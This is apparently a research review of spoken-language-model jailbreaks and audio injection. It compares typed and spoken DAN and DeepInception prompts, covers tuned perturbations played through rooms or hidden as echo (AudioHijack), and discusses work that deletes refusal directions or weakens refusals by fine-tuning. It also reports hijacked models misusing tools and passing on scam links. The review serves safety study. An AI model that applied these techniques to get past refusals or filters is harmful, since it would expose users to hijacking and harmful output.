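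DAN and DeepInception make a cleaner comparison, with one try each and the same words in both forms. Their averages fell in speech, but Peng and colleagues' results for individual models show that this depended on the kind of model:

| Kind of model | DAN, typed | DAN, spoken | DeepInception, typed | DeepInception, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, with a Whisper encoder (4 models) | 34.2% | 11.5% | 37.3% | 16.8% |
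| Open, with another continuous encoder (3) | 22.8% | 24.5% | 43.6% | 31.8% |
| Open, with discrete audio tokens (3) | 60.0% | 25.5% | 48.1% | 14.2% |
| Closed (2) | 6.5% | 39.1% | 8.5% | 28.3% |

Speech helped the attacker on the two closed models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, DAN succeeded on 12% of requests when typed and 72% when spoken. On GPT-4o, DeepInception succeeded on 2% when typed and 25% when spoken. Plain requests and the other two text attacks also succeeded more often in speech on both models. The DAN figures come from a single template, so another template could give quite different results.

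### Voices, topics and model design

Peng and colleagues also varied the voice that read the plain requests, using male and female voices, three accents, three other text-to-speech systems and six human speakers. The average rates stayed between 21.5% and 24.5%, with the human recordings at the bottom of that range. Some individual models changed more. A British accent halved SALMONN's rate, from 38.6% to 19.1%, while all three non-American accents raised Spirit LM's from 27% to about 40%.

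Translating the requests had a larger effect. The average success rate fell from 22.1% in English to between 6.5% (Russian) and 18.9% (Chinese), perhaps because many of the models understand other languages poorly. But Portuguese raised Qwen2-Audio's rate from 7.3% to 27.2%. Across all the attacks, requests for hate and harassment succeeded least often, at an average of 41%. Requests on less explicit topics such as misinformation succeeded more often, and one request for a fake news story worked 67% of the time.

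Peng and colleagues' main claim about model design is that discrete audio tokens help a model refuse spoken requests it would refuse as text. They base this on benchmark results for GLM-4-Voice, which uses discrete tokens and gave harmful answers to 18.7% of typed requests and 19.5% of spoken ones. They contrast it with LLaMA-Omni, which uses continuous features and whose internal activity didn't separate harmful spoken requests from harmless ones.

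The evidence for this is thin. Elsewhere the paper gives GLM-4-Voice's spoken rate as 26.4%, which would make the gap nearly 8 points. The other two models with discrete tokens, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, had some of the largest gaps between text and speech. The gap was less than half a point for Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN, which use continuous features. How developers train a model to connect speech with text probably matters more than the format of the audio.

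### Moving one word into the audio

An attacker who can send both text and audio can also type most of the request. Yang and colleagues removed the one harmful word from each typed request and had a voice spell it aloud. In a harmless version, the text would ask how to bake a certain thing and the voice would spell "cake". The text also contained jailbreak instructions, including one telling the model not to mention the missing word.

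Yang and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50 requests from AdvBench, with five tries each. Plain typed requests never succeeded. Their jailbreak spelled out a single word of each request letter by letter. It succeeded on 27% of requests when the letters were typed and 71% when a voice read them and the rest stayed as text. Moving the word into audio mattered much more than spelling it, since the jailbreak still succeeded on 63% of requests when the voice read the word normally. Yang and colleagues think Gemini's safety filter checks for openly harmful content, which neither the text nor the audio contained.

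In *JALMBench*, the same method succeeded on 94% of requests with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 35% with GPT-4o. It succeeded on less than 6% with each of the three models that use discrete tokens, possibly because those models couldn't put the letters together.

### Where the findings conflict

Other teams' results for read-aloud prompts seem hard to reconcile:

| Source | Prompts | Target | Typed | Spoken |
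|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | five well-known jailbreaks | GPT-4o's phone app | not tested | 3% |
| *AudioJailbreak* | five published methods | three open end-to-end models | 42.7% | 9.1% |
| *The Alignment Curse* | persuasion | five recent end-to-end models | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The decimals are scores from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing the harmful content was.

Ling and colleagues conclude that text jailbreaks carry over poorly to speech, but their results support this only for some methods. On three commercial models that received transcribed speech, GCG's near-random text scored between 0 and 0.22 for compliance, while AutoDAN's readable prompts scored between 0.56 and 0.82. The team sent all the prompts through a near-ultrasonic channel, so the scores reflect any distortion from that channel as well as the effect of reading the text aloud.

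The tests used very different prompts. Shen and colleagues played long, well-known jailbreaks to a product whose developer had probably seen them. The *AudioJailbreak* team also used published methods, several of which produce long recordings. *The Alignment Curse* used persuasion prompts, which were new paragraphs written for each request. These prompts scored 0.75 typed and 0.74 spoken on the June 2025 version of GPT-4o.

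### Why some prompts fail aloud

Many read-aloud prompts are too long for the model to process. The recordings in *AudioJailbreak* lasted about 41 seconds for DeepInception, 56 for DAN and 136 for a multilingual attack. Many open models reuse the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which takes at most 30 seconds of audio. SpeechGPT has a limit of 512 tokens, which these recordings would reach after about 18 seconds. The typed prompts needed roughly a tenth as many tokens.

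The results for different kinds of model in *JALMBench* fit this explanation well. DAN lost two-thirds of its success on the models with Whisper encoders and none on the three with other continuous encoders. The in-context attack also did worse as it got longer. Its average spoken success rate fell from 31% with one example to 19% with two and 11% with three, when the recordings averaged five and a half minutes. Length doesn't explain the results for the closed models, where long prompts did better in speech than in text.

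**Some jailbreak text can't be read aloud accurately.** GCG's suffixes contain invented words and symbols. In the suffixes the *AudioJailbreak* team made, about 7% of the characters were punctuation, which a synthetic voice skips. A speech recogniser got 49% of the words wrong when transcribing the spoken suffixes. Ling and colleagues often measured error rates above 75% for GCG, compared with under 5% for AutoDAN. Cascaded systems are affected most, because their language model receives only the garbled transcript. *The Alignment Curse* tested code-like prompts, whose formatting disappears in speech. When read aloud, these prompts lost 42% to 69% of their score on three models, but only about 15% on Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o, the two most capable models in the study.

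The app that Shen and colleagues tested sometimes replied before the audio reached the request, which helps explain their 3% success rate. The other teams gave the models complete recordings, so early replies can't explain their results.

**Transcription errors.** Garbled words ruin a carefully built suffix, but they may make a plain request more likely to succeed. *AudioJailbreak* tested FunAudioLLM, a cascaded system, and found that it gave harmful answers to spoken requests more often than to typed ones, even though the language model received text in both cases. The paper suggests that small errors from the synthetic voice and the recogniser weakened the model's refusals. If so, a cascade can be less safe with spoken requests than its text model is with typed ones. The result comes from one system and 50 requests, and the paper didn't test whether correcting the transcripts removed the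 effect.

How well a text jailbreak works when read aloud may depend partly on how closely speech matches text inside the model. Where the match is close, both refusals and jailbreaks should carry over, as persuasion did on Qwen2.5-Omni in *The Alignment Curse*. Chen and colleagues also changed the voice's tone, its speed and the text-to-speech system, and the match could still be close enough for their theorem to apply. A poor match can weaken both refusals and jailbreaks, as it did on LLaMA-Omni, where refusals of plain requests mostly failed in speech and the DAN jailbreak worked less well spoken than typed. It doesn't always weaken both, though. On InteractiveOmni, read-aloud jailbreaks lost more than half their score, but the model still gave almost no harmful answers to plain spoken requests.

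None of these explanations accounts for why spoken attacks succeed more often on closed models. Most likely, developers trained these models to resist well-known jailbreaks in typed form, and this training only partly covers the same words in speech. The in-context attack never succeeded when typed to either closed model, but it succeeded on 66% of requests when spoken to Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *The Alignment Curse*, newly written prompts, which no developer could have trained against, did not succeed more often on GPT-4o when spoken. Both closed models are old, however, and developers may since have added spoken versions of these attacks to their training.

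### What carries over

| Input | Kind of model | Effect of speaking it | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | most end-to-end models | little change | refusals carry over with the meaning |
| Plain harmful request | LLaMA-Omni, VITA-1.0 | succeeds far more often | text refusals don't reach the audio |
| Plain harmful request | one cascaded system | succeeds more often | transcription errors may weaken refusals |
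| Persuasive paragraph | most end-to-end models | works nearly as well or slightly better | the meaning survives and the recording is short enough |
| Long role-play or story | open models with short audio limits | usually works much less well | the model can't process the whole recording |
| Well-known jailbreak | closed models from 2024 and early 2025, tested with audio files | works better | training against the typed version may not cover speech |
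| Long jailbreak | live voice app | mostly fails | the app replies too early or recognises the prompt |
| Code-like prompt | older or less capable end-to-end models | loses about half its effect | the voice drops the formatting |
| Near-random suffix | cascaded systems | mostly fails | the transcript is garbled |
| Typed request with one spoken word | Gemini 1.5 Pro | works much better | neither input looks harmful by itself |

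## Do tuned sounds work on closed models and through the air?

A spoken jailbreak prompt can work on a new model or from across a room, as long as the model can still make out the words. A tuned perturbation, which an attacker computes against one model's weights, is less robust to these changes. Most of the high success rates come from tests in which researchers fed the audio file directly into the same model.

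Three things could stop a tuned sound from working outside the laboratory. The target's weights may be hidden, so the attacker has to tune the sound on a surrogate model. The sound may have to pass through a loudspeaker, a room, a microphone and compression software. The user may also say something the attacker didn't expect. People who jailbreak their own assistant choose the request and can often upload the sound as a file, which leaves hidden weights as the only obstacle. Someone trying to hijack a stranger's phone may face all three.

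### From one model to another

Older attacks on speech recognisers give some reason to expect perturbations to carry over. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists nine such attacks that didn't need the target's weights. One, Occam, was a physical attack on commercial speech services, and another, ZQ-Attack, sent the target no test queries.

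Newer results are mixed. Xie and colleagues tuned perturbations on a CTC recogniser, which labels each short slice of sound separately. On a different CTC recogniser, the perturbations raised the share of wrongly transcribed words from 2% to as much as 19%. Four versions of the attack barely affected Whisper, which writes its transcript token by token. Its error rate stayed within about 1.5 points of the normal 4%. This is reassuring for the many open speech models that reuse Whisper's encoder.

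*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes a method that did transfer to other models. It alters the features that a speech network extracts from a recording, then uses a neural vocoder to turn them back into sound. Recordings made this way using a small Whisper model also misled larger and smaller versions of Whisper, as well as CTC recognisers. This may be because changing these features affects something that many models rely on, whereas tiny changes to individual audio samples exploit the quirks of one model. But both papers measured transcription errors, which are much easier to cause than the particular kind of answer a jailbreak has to produce.

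*AudioJailbreak* reports the broadest test on speech models, in which Chen and colleagues added perturbations to spoken harmful requests. They tuned the perturbations on each of eight open models, then tried them on the other seven, two further open models and GPT-4o's audio model. They counted a request as a success if any of ten tries worked, and excluded requests that the target model answered without an attack.

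On GPT-4o, the success rate was 0% whichever model the sounds were tuned on. On Qwen2-Audio, it was between 0% and 4%, apparently across all 50 requests, and sounds tuned on its predecessor, Qwen-Audio, never worked. Sounds tuned on Qwen-Audio succeeded on 100% of the requests with SALMONN, but every figure for SALMONN is a multiple of a third, which suggests that only three requests were left to test.

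Yu and colleagues report that AdvWave succeeded on 87% of JailbreakBench requests with GPT-4o Realtime, but the version of AdvWave for closed models changes only the words.

### Sounds played after the user speaks

Chen and colleagues had more success on GPT-4o with what they call a weak adversary. The victim is the user, who asks an ordinary question that the attacker doesn't know in advance. When the user finishes, the attacker plays a short sound.

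To handle unknown questions, the researchers tuned each sound on many questions, averaging the loss over five at a time. On Qwen-Audio, these sounds worked on at least 73% of new questions. Sounds tuned on a single question almost never worked on others.

The attacker's goal is also easier. In the main tests, the sound only had to make the model answer a harmless question with one fixed, rude refusal. Chen and colleagues count this as a jailbreak because a model shouldn't speak to users that way, but it's closer to an audio injection, since the attacker gets no forbidden information. When they tuned a sound for one known question and supplied it as a file, it worked nearly every time on most of the eight open models. They suggest that a fixed sentence is easier to force than a coherent harmful answer, and that safety training rarely covers this case.

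On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 13% to 34% of questions, depending on the surrogate. Each question again got ten tries, so the success rate for a single try could be as low as 1.3% with the worst surrogate and 3.4% with the best.

The version Chen and colleagues used on GPT-4o was also easy to hear. They added the perturbation to a voice that told the model to ignore the user and give the rude reply. In one example, GPT-4o ignored the voice without the perturbation and correctly answered the user's question about how many stars the solar system has, but it obeyed the voice once the perturbation was added. The perturbation seems to have helped, but Chen and colleagues don't report a comparison with random changes to the same voice. Best-of-N succeeded on GPT-4o with random changes and enough tries, so the tuning may not have been necessary.

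They also made disguised versions that hid the perturbation in harmless speech, sound effects or music. These worked well on the open models when supplied as audio files, but the tests on GPT-4o and through loudspeakers used only the version with the spoken instruction.

### What a room does to a perturbation

Sound from a loudspeaker reaches a microphone directly and also after bouncing off walls and furniture. A reflection that travels four metres further than the direct sound arrives about 12 milliseconds later, or 187 samples at the usual rate for speech. The microphone picks up the sum of all these delayed copies:

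*y(t) = r(0)·x(t) + r(1)·x(t − 1) + r(2)·x(t − 2) + …*

Here *x* is the sound leaving the loudspeaker and *y* is what arrives at the microphone. The values of *r*, called the room impulse response, give the strength of each delayed copy and are roughly what a microphone would record after a single sharp click. Moderate echo leaves speech intelligible but smears a perturbation that depends on the exact value of each sample.

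Chen and colleagues dealt with this by simulating echo during the tuning. At each step, they passed the sound through several different room responses and averaged the loss. Let *c* be the original recording, *δ* the perturbation, *uᵢ* a user's question and *rⱼ* a room response. The attacker looks for the *δ* that gives the lowest average, over all the questions and rooms, of:

*L( uᵢ followed by rⱼ ∗ (c + δ) )*

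The symbol ∗ stands for the sum in the previous formula. The attacker searches for one sound that works after many questions and in many rooms.

They tested the tuned sounds in a 10 by 4 metre room, with noise from an air conditioner, a clock, traffic and people talking outside. One loudspeaker played the user's question and another played the attacker's sound, while an iPhone recorded both. They then gave the recording to the same open model they had used to tune the sound.

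Without the echo simulation, the attack never worked on Qwen-Audio, even though the perturbation could be as loud as the file format allowed. With the simulation, and both loudspeakers a metre from the phone, it succeeded on 100% of questions when they stood on opposite sides. When they stood on the same side, 60 degrees apart, it succeeded on 70%. Distance also mattered. These are averages over the eight open models, with the loudspeakers on opposite sides:

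| Distance from the phone | Success on a single try | Success within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 78% | 99% |
| 2 metres | 60% | 81% |
| 3 metres | 37% | 60% |

I'd treat the exact figures with some caution. For six of the eight models, the single-try rate fell by exactly 16 points between one and two metres and by exactly 24 between two and three. Separate measurements on different models would normally vary more, so an independent repeat would be useful.

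The tests also avoided the problem of timing the sound in a live conversation, because the models received finished recordings. Chen and colleagues did build a device that detected the end of a question and responded within about 25 milliseconds. They argue that a live assistant would still take in the extra sound, because modern assistants keep listening after they begin to answer.

### Phones, noise reduction and compression

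Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, also found that a perturbation has to be prepared to survive playback and recording. They tuned bursts of noise to make Qwen2-Audio output a wake phrase or a command, such as one to delete calendar events. The bursts worked every time as files but failed every time when a laptop played them and an iPhone 15 recorded them.

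The researchers then altered the sound at random during the tuning so that it would work despite such changes. Shifting it in time and adding noise made no difference. Combining time shifts with random gaps in the spectrum raised the success rate to 70%, and using all three alterations raised it to 100%. Each figure comes from ten answers generated with different random seeds, so it is weak evidence of how results would vary between rooms. No user was speaking, and success meant only that the model wrote the target words, not that an assistant deleted anything.

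They also processed the sound further before giving it to the model. These are the success rates for the wake phrase:

| Further processing | Original file | Phone recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sample rate changed by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at 100% | 70% | 0% |
| Neural codec, four lower-quality settings | 0% | 0% |
| Neural codec, highest-quality setting | 50% | 0% |

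A neural codec, which compresses sound with a trained network and then rebuilds it, stopped the attack almost completely. Some milder processing stopped it only when the sound had already passed through the room. A product that resamples or compresses its microphone signal might therefore block such a sound by accident. But an attacker who knew about the processing could include it in the tuning, and Sadasivan and colleagues expect that this would often work.

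Ordinary compression weakened the attacks in *AudioJailbreak* much less. The attack played after the user's question still succeeded more than 90% of the time after MP3 or AAC compression, or added noise. The success rate of the attack that uses spoken harmful requests fell further but stayed above 20%. Chen and colleagues mention that some of their recordings worked without any perturbation, so the spoken instruction may explain part of this robustness.

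Disrupting a conversation is easier than controlling it. Sadasivan and colleagues tuned a noise on 100 speech clips and then added it to 2,000 clips. It raised the average word error rate to 55%, compared with 21% for random noise of similar strength. They also played it through the air alongside 25 clips, and the model's transcripts became much less certain than with random noise. An attacker could use such a noise to make an assistant useless without knowing in advance what anyone would say.

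### AudioHijack and the doctored recording

In AudioHijack, the injection attack by a different team also led by a Chen, the attacker doctors a recording that the user later gives to an assistant, so the sound doesn't need to be played in a room. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask about the recording.

Chen and colleagues tune the perturbation until the model begins its answer with a sentence the attacker has chosen, such as an announcement that it will search the web. The model then tends to do what it has announced, so the attack can work even on models that don't normally follow spoken instructions.

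To make one recording work with many requests, the researchers tuned it on 100 typed and spoken instructions and tested it on 100 others. They had noticed that failed attacks coincided with the model giving more weight to the user's instruction than to the recording. They therefore added a penalty to the loss whenever the model's attention to the recording fell below a set level. (Attention weights determine how much each earlier token influences the next one.)

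They tested both steps on Voxtral-Mini, a small open model from Mistral AI. Recordings tuned on a single request, without the penalty, produced the intended behaviour 18% to 65% of the time on new requests, depending on the behaviour. Tuning on many requests raised this to at least 77%, and the penalty added another 1 to 14 percentage points.

To get a gradient through models that use discrete audio tokens, Chen and colleagues replaced the choice of a single codebook entry with a weighted mixture of entries when computing the gradient, but kept the single choice when running the model. This worked well on GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, which each have more than 16,300 audio tokens. It worked much less well on SpeechGPT, which has 1,000 tokens, and success rates there were 15% to 42%. They think the small vocabulary gives the search too few options.

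**Hiding the change as echo.** An ordinary perturbation adds noise to the recording. AudioHijack instead applies a slightly different echo to each fifth of a second, starting from the response of a real room and adjusting it during the tuning, so the result resembles a recording made in a reverberant room. AudioHijack scored 3.16 on a standard measure of speech quality, compared with 2.23 for the better of two methods that add noise. But the researchers compared AudioHijack's audio with an echoing copy of the original, and the other methods' audio with the clean original. They also ran no listening tests, so their claim that users wouldn't notice the change rests on computed measures.

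Across 13 open models, the attack produced six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming to be unable to hear the recording, refusing a harmless request, stating a falsehood, passing on a scam link, taking on a strange persona and misusing a tool. Average success rates on unseen requests ranged from 79% to 96%. The tool tests covered only three models, which could search the web, download files, read a calendar and send email. When the attack required Voxtral-Mini to read the calendar and then email the contents, the model often asked the user to confirm before sending, and the success rate fell to 59%.

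The attack also worked inside longer recordings, though less reliably. The researchers altered 15 seconds of a clip to try to make Gemma-3n, the smallest of the models, reply that it couldn't hear anything. This worked 97% of the time in a one-minute clip and 58% in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89%.

### The tests on Microsoft and Mistral services

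Chen and colleagues then sent doctored files to three commercial services, one on Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI. They had tuned the files on open models they ran themselves. For each misbehaviour, they selected 50 attempts that had already succeeded locally:

| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it can't hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
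| Refuses a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a scam link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Takes on a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For the first two services, the surrogate was the open version of the same model. Voxtral Small shares the surrogate's audio encoder but has a different language model, with 24 billion parameters instead of 3 billion. The average across the six misbehaviours was about 75% on Azure, 72% on Voxtral Mini and 45% on Voxtral Small.

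The attack therefore weakens as the target becomes less like the surrogate, even when the two share a major component. Selecting successful attempts also inflates the figures in all three columns. Some of the drop could be due to chance, since an attack that worked once may fail when repeated. The scam link's success rate fell most on Voxtral Small, probably because a web address has to be exactly right.

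These results are weak evidence about a product such as ChatGPT or Gemini, whose developer publishes no closely related speech model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack transfers poorly between model families. The services were also bare models with tools the researchers defined, so the tests didn't include the confirmation screens and permissions of a finished app.

These results are strong evidence about voice agents built on openly published weights. A business that builds one has to assume that attackers can compute gradients for it, even if the agent runs behind a web service. Slightly different instructions or tool formats reduced the attack's success rate but didn't stop it.

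### Which obstacles has one attack overcome together?

Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, imagine a viral video that hijacks devices in millions of homes, but they tested a much more limited attack. They hid a trigger for a harmful answer in a recording of someone asking about the weather. The attack succeeded 60% to 78% of the time on average across five open models, depending on the scoring method. They had full access to the models' weights and supplied the sound as a file. They didn't test the attack on other models or with loudspeakers, compression or background noise.

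The other attacks overcame more of the obstacles, but none overcame all three:

| Attack | Hidden weights | Loudspeaker and room | Unknown user request |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AudioJailbreak*, harmful request, GPT-4o | failed | not tested | not needed |
| *AudioJailbreak*, sound after the user, GPT-4o | 13% to 34% within ten tries | not tested | unclear |
| *AudioJailbreak*, sound after the user, open models | not tested in the room | worked at 1 to 3 metres | unclear |
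| Sadasivan and colleagues, spoken-command noise | not tested | worked, distance not given | no user speaking |
| AudioHijack, Azure and Mistral | worked with the same or related open weights | not tested | worked |

Two entries are "unclear" because Chen and colleagues don't say whether they tuned the sounds in their GPT-4o and loudspeaker tests on the same questions they tested. If they did, each test overcame only one obstacle, either a closed model or playback through the air. The sounds might still have failed on new questions, because a sound tuned on one question almost never worked on another. Chen and colleagues showed that their sounds could work on new questions, but only in separate tests with files on open models.

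AudioHijack offers the strongest evidence of overcoming two of these obstacles, because the recordings sent to commercial services were tuned without knowledge of the user's request. But the attacker had open weights that matched or closely resembled the target's. The clearest result for a harmful request to a closed model with no open relative is the 0% success rate on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. None of these experiments tested tuned sounds on the leading voice products of late 2026.

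Hidden speech has come closer to a complete attack than tuned sounds have. Ling and colleagues' near-ultrasonic prompts worked through the air, and so did inaudible instructions played to a Doubao phone while volunteers made their own requests. Neither attack needed the target's weights or a tuned perturbation, because the models recognized the words.

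## Does the model miss the harm or notice it and answer anyway?

A model that follows an instruction hidden in background noise has recognised the words. To refuse a harmful request, it also has to recognise that the request is harmful and act on that. A detailed harmful answer shows that the model understood what the user wanted, but not whether it missed the harm or noticed it and answered anyway.

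The remedy depends on why the model answers. If a panicked voice or an echo hides the harm, developers need models with better perception, or safety training on a wider range of speech. If the model registers the harm and still complies, better perception won't help, and developers need a stronger link between recognizing harm and refusing. Success rates don't show which failure occurred, and neither does the theorem in *The Alignment Curse*, which limits how far success rates for spoken and typed attacks can differ.

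In this section, a model "notices" harm if its internal activity contains information about the harm and that information can influence the answer. Testing these two conditions takes different experiments.

### Probes, directions and patches

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one fact from hidden states. For example, researchers could record a layer's hidden states for 200 spoken questions about cooking and 200 about football, train a probe on half of them to identify the topic, and test it on the rest. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe rates a random cooking question as more likely to be about cooking than a random football question, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high score shows that the layer carries information that distinguishes the two groups, but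 not that the model uses that information. The probe may also have learned a difference other than topic, such as the cooking questions being longer.

To test influence, researchers have to change the activity. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the hidden states of text models over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, then subtracted the second average from the first. The result is the refusal direction, *r*. To delete it, they removed the part of each hidden state *x* that lies along it:

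*x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂*

Here *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1. If *x* is (3, 4) and *r̂* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Deleting the direction stopped most refusals in 13 open models. Adding the direction, which is called steering, made one model refuse to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Activation patching copies activity from one run of a model into another. For example, a model might correctly hear "boil an egg" in a clean recording but hear "boil a leg" in a noisy one. Researchers replay the noisy recording, replace one layer's activity with that from the clean run, and check whether the model now hears "boil an egg". If it does, the copied activity is enough to undo the effect of the noise.

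Text models represent harmfulness and refusal partly separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that steering along a harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to make the model refuse without reversing its judgement of the harm. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverge in certain layers. It also reports that some text jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal and others the harmfulness signal, so even in text models the answer depends on the jailbreak.

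### The gap between risk and refusal

*AEGIS*, from September 2026, is the most direct attempt to answer this question for audio. It studied six open models: Qwen2-Audio, VITA-1.5, Ultravox, Phi-4-Multimodal, Voxtral Small and Gemma 4 E4B. It took its attacks from *AJailBench*, parts of *JALMBench* that include spelled-out words, and the benchmark of spoken dialogues paired with innocent typed questions.

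The researchers measured recognition by training a separate probe at each layer to distinguish harmful inputs that had received unsafe answers from harmless inputs that had received safe ones. To measure refusal, they converted each layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last. They then added up the probabilities of tokens that begin common refusals and averaged the total over the whole answer.

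In Qwen2-Audio, the probes became more accurate through the middle and later layers, while the refusal measure stayed near zero even at the end. The other five models showed a similar pattern. The researchers call this difference the risk-to-refusal gap and conclude that the models detected the risk but did not act on it.

The low refusal measure adds little to that argument. The researchers had selected attacks that succeeded, so the models were bound to show little sign of refusing. Averaging over the answer lowers the figure further. If a refusal opener is certain at the first of 50 tokens and very unlikely afterwards, the average is only 0.02. (The measure isn't useless, since it rose sharply once the researchers added their defence.)

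The conclusion therefore depends on the probes, which may have detected something other than harm. The harmless recordings used to train the team's defence were mostly ordinary instructions. If the probes used the same recordings, they could have scored well by distinguishing two-person dialogues from single speakers. Harmless dialogues and role-plays would be a better comparison. The defence, which relies on similar mid-layer information, still worked on a benchmark left out of its training, which suggests that the signal is more general. But for some models, there were few successful attacks to study. Ultravox gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of the dialogues, which would be about five of the 1,364 in the full set.

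### Harm that a probe can read but refusal doesn't depend on

Foo and Lee show why a good probe score isn't enough. In Qwen2.5-Omni, they deleted a refusal direction at one place at a time. They paired 588 harmful spoken requests with harmless ones on the same subject, such as a request to write malware with a question about how security teams contain it. They computed the direction from some categories of harm and tested it on four others.

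The score is the logarithm of the odds that the answer opens with a refusal rather than an agreement. It started at 6.85, or odds of roughly 940 to 1 of refusing. Deleting the direction at layer 16 lowered it to −0.25, or slightly less than even odds of refusing.

| Where they deleted the direction | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| Projector | −0.01 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
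| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

At layer 8, the same direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.997, but deleting it there had little effect. Deleting the directions at layers 8 to 15 together lowered the score by 6.01. The early layers may still contribute, with later layers compensating when only one layer loses the information. However, layer 15 has a large effect on its own, which could explain much of the drop.

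Speech and text share most of this mechanism, but the transfer is stronger from text to speech than from speech to text. The direction computed from typed requests was almost fully effective on spoken ones, while the direction computed from speech had 73% as much effect on typed requests as the typed direction did. Shared wording can't fully explain the transfer, because the effect was still 75% as large on 47 recordings of paraphrased requests.

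Some of the main reported effect probably comes from phrasing, because the harmful requests were natural commands while the harmless ones came from templates. When Foo and Lee computed the direction using naturally written harmless prompts, the effect at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79, though it was still far larger than at layer 8. They therefore describe the direction as linked to refusal rather than as a pure measure of harm.

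A lower score also led to very different behaviour across models. Deletion turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, compared with 49% for Voxtral Mini and 10% for Ultravox. The study used plainly read requests with no jailbreaks, so it identifies something an attack could disable but doesn't show that any attack works this way.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Refusals can also disappear without an attacker. Businesses often fine-tune an open model, training it further on their own data. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned three speech models on harmless spoken questions, changing the language model but not the audio encoder. They tested the models on spoken harmful requests from AdvBench.

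The damage depended on which questions were used. For Kimi-Audio, using the quarter whose wording was closest to harmful requests, as measured by a separate text model, raised the share of harmful answers from 4.6% to 87.1%. A random quarter raised it only to 5.4%, but a random three-quarters raised it to 32.7%. The highest rates for the other two models were 37.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni, up from 0.2%, and 32.1% for Audio Flamingo 3, up from 7.7%. The selected questions would look innocent to anyone checking them. For example, by one measure of similarity, a question about when the polio vaccine was developed was among the closest to a request for hacking instructions.

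The models hadn't simply become worse at everything. The team gave a spoken reasoning test to one weakened version of each model. These versions gave harmful answers to 24% to 66% of the AdvBench requests, but their reasoning accuracy fell by only 5.3 points for Kimi-Audio and 4.0 for Audio Flamingo 3, and rose by 0.7 for Qwen2.5-Omni.

Roh and colleagues then measured how strongly the hidden states pointed along each model's original refusal direction. In Audio Flamingo 3, training on a selected quarter of the recordings reduced this measure from about 186 to 34 at layer 26, and the model gave harmful answers to 20% of requests. Training on typed transcripts of the same questions left the measure almost unchanged, and the model gave harmful answers to 2% of requests. In this model, refusal of spoken requests seems easy to weaken by training on speech, but not by training on the same words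 as text.

Qwen2.5-Omni behaved differently. Training on speech cut its signal from about 310 to 37 and training on text cut it to 42, but the text-trained model gave harmful answers more often (16% against 9%), so the strength of the signal doesn't fully explain the behaviour. The measurement is also shaky, because Roh and colleagues computed the direction it relies on by comparing 519 refused requests with the only one the original model had answered.

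The researchers conclude that the fine-tuned models still detect harm but no longer refuse. Their main argument is that the audio encoder hadn't changed. But an unchanged encoder only guarantees that the language model receives the same representation of the sound. The training did change the later layers, so the model could have lost its ability to recognise harm there, and they didn't probe for that.

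Better evidence comes from adding a written instruction to refuse harmful requests. This cut harmful answers from 66% to 0% in one fine-tuned version of Kimi-Audio, and to below 1% in the other two models. The instruction didn't identify which requests were harmful, so the models could presumably still recognize them. A matching test on harmless requests would make this evidence more convincing, since a model that refused everything would get the same result.

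Roh and colleagues contrast this with text models, where they say fine-tuning overwrites both detection and refusal. But Zhao and colleagues found that text models they had trained to accept harmful instructions kept nearly the same internal judgement of harm. The separation between recognising harm and refusing to answer therefore probably isn't specific to audio.

### Does one diagnosis fit every attack?

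The case that the model notices the harm and answers anyway is strongest for attacks that work through wording, because these make up much of the *AEGIS* collection. None of its three benchmarks consists of gradient-tuned waveforms. When heavy echo garbles a recording, it remains plausible that the model answers because it mishears the request.

To study vocal delivery, Qian and Li measured Qwen2-Audio's internal activity on a separate set of 200 examples. Neutral speech scored +0.42 along the refusal direction, while panicked speech scored −0.31, commanding speech −0.24 and fast speech −0.18. They also patched one of the model's 784 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Restoring benign activity in that head made harmful answers less frequent, and a random patch had little effect, but they give no figures for the change. They treat these results as a source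 of hypotheses. The refusal signal would also be weak if panic had hidden the harm, so these measurements can't show whether the model missed the harm or noticed it and answered anyway.

Patching works well against tuned perturbations, but it has the same limitation. Djanibekov and colleagues copied activity from a clean recording into Qwen2-Audio while it processed the tuned version. This raised the share of attacks that failed from 20.5% to as much as 99%. Patching helped in both the audio encoder and the language model, and in the language model, replacing the 5% of activations that the perturbation had changed most was enough. The perturbation evidently acts through that activity, but the copied activity would restore either recognition of the harm or refusal, so we can't tell from this result which one was lost.

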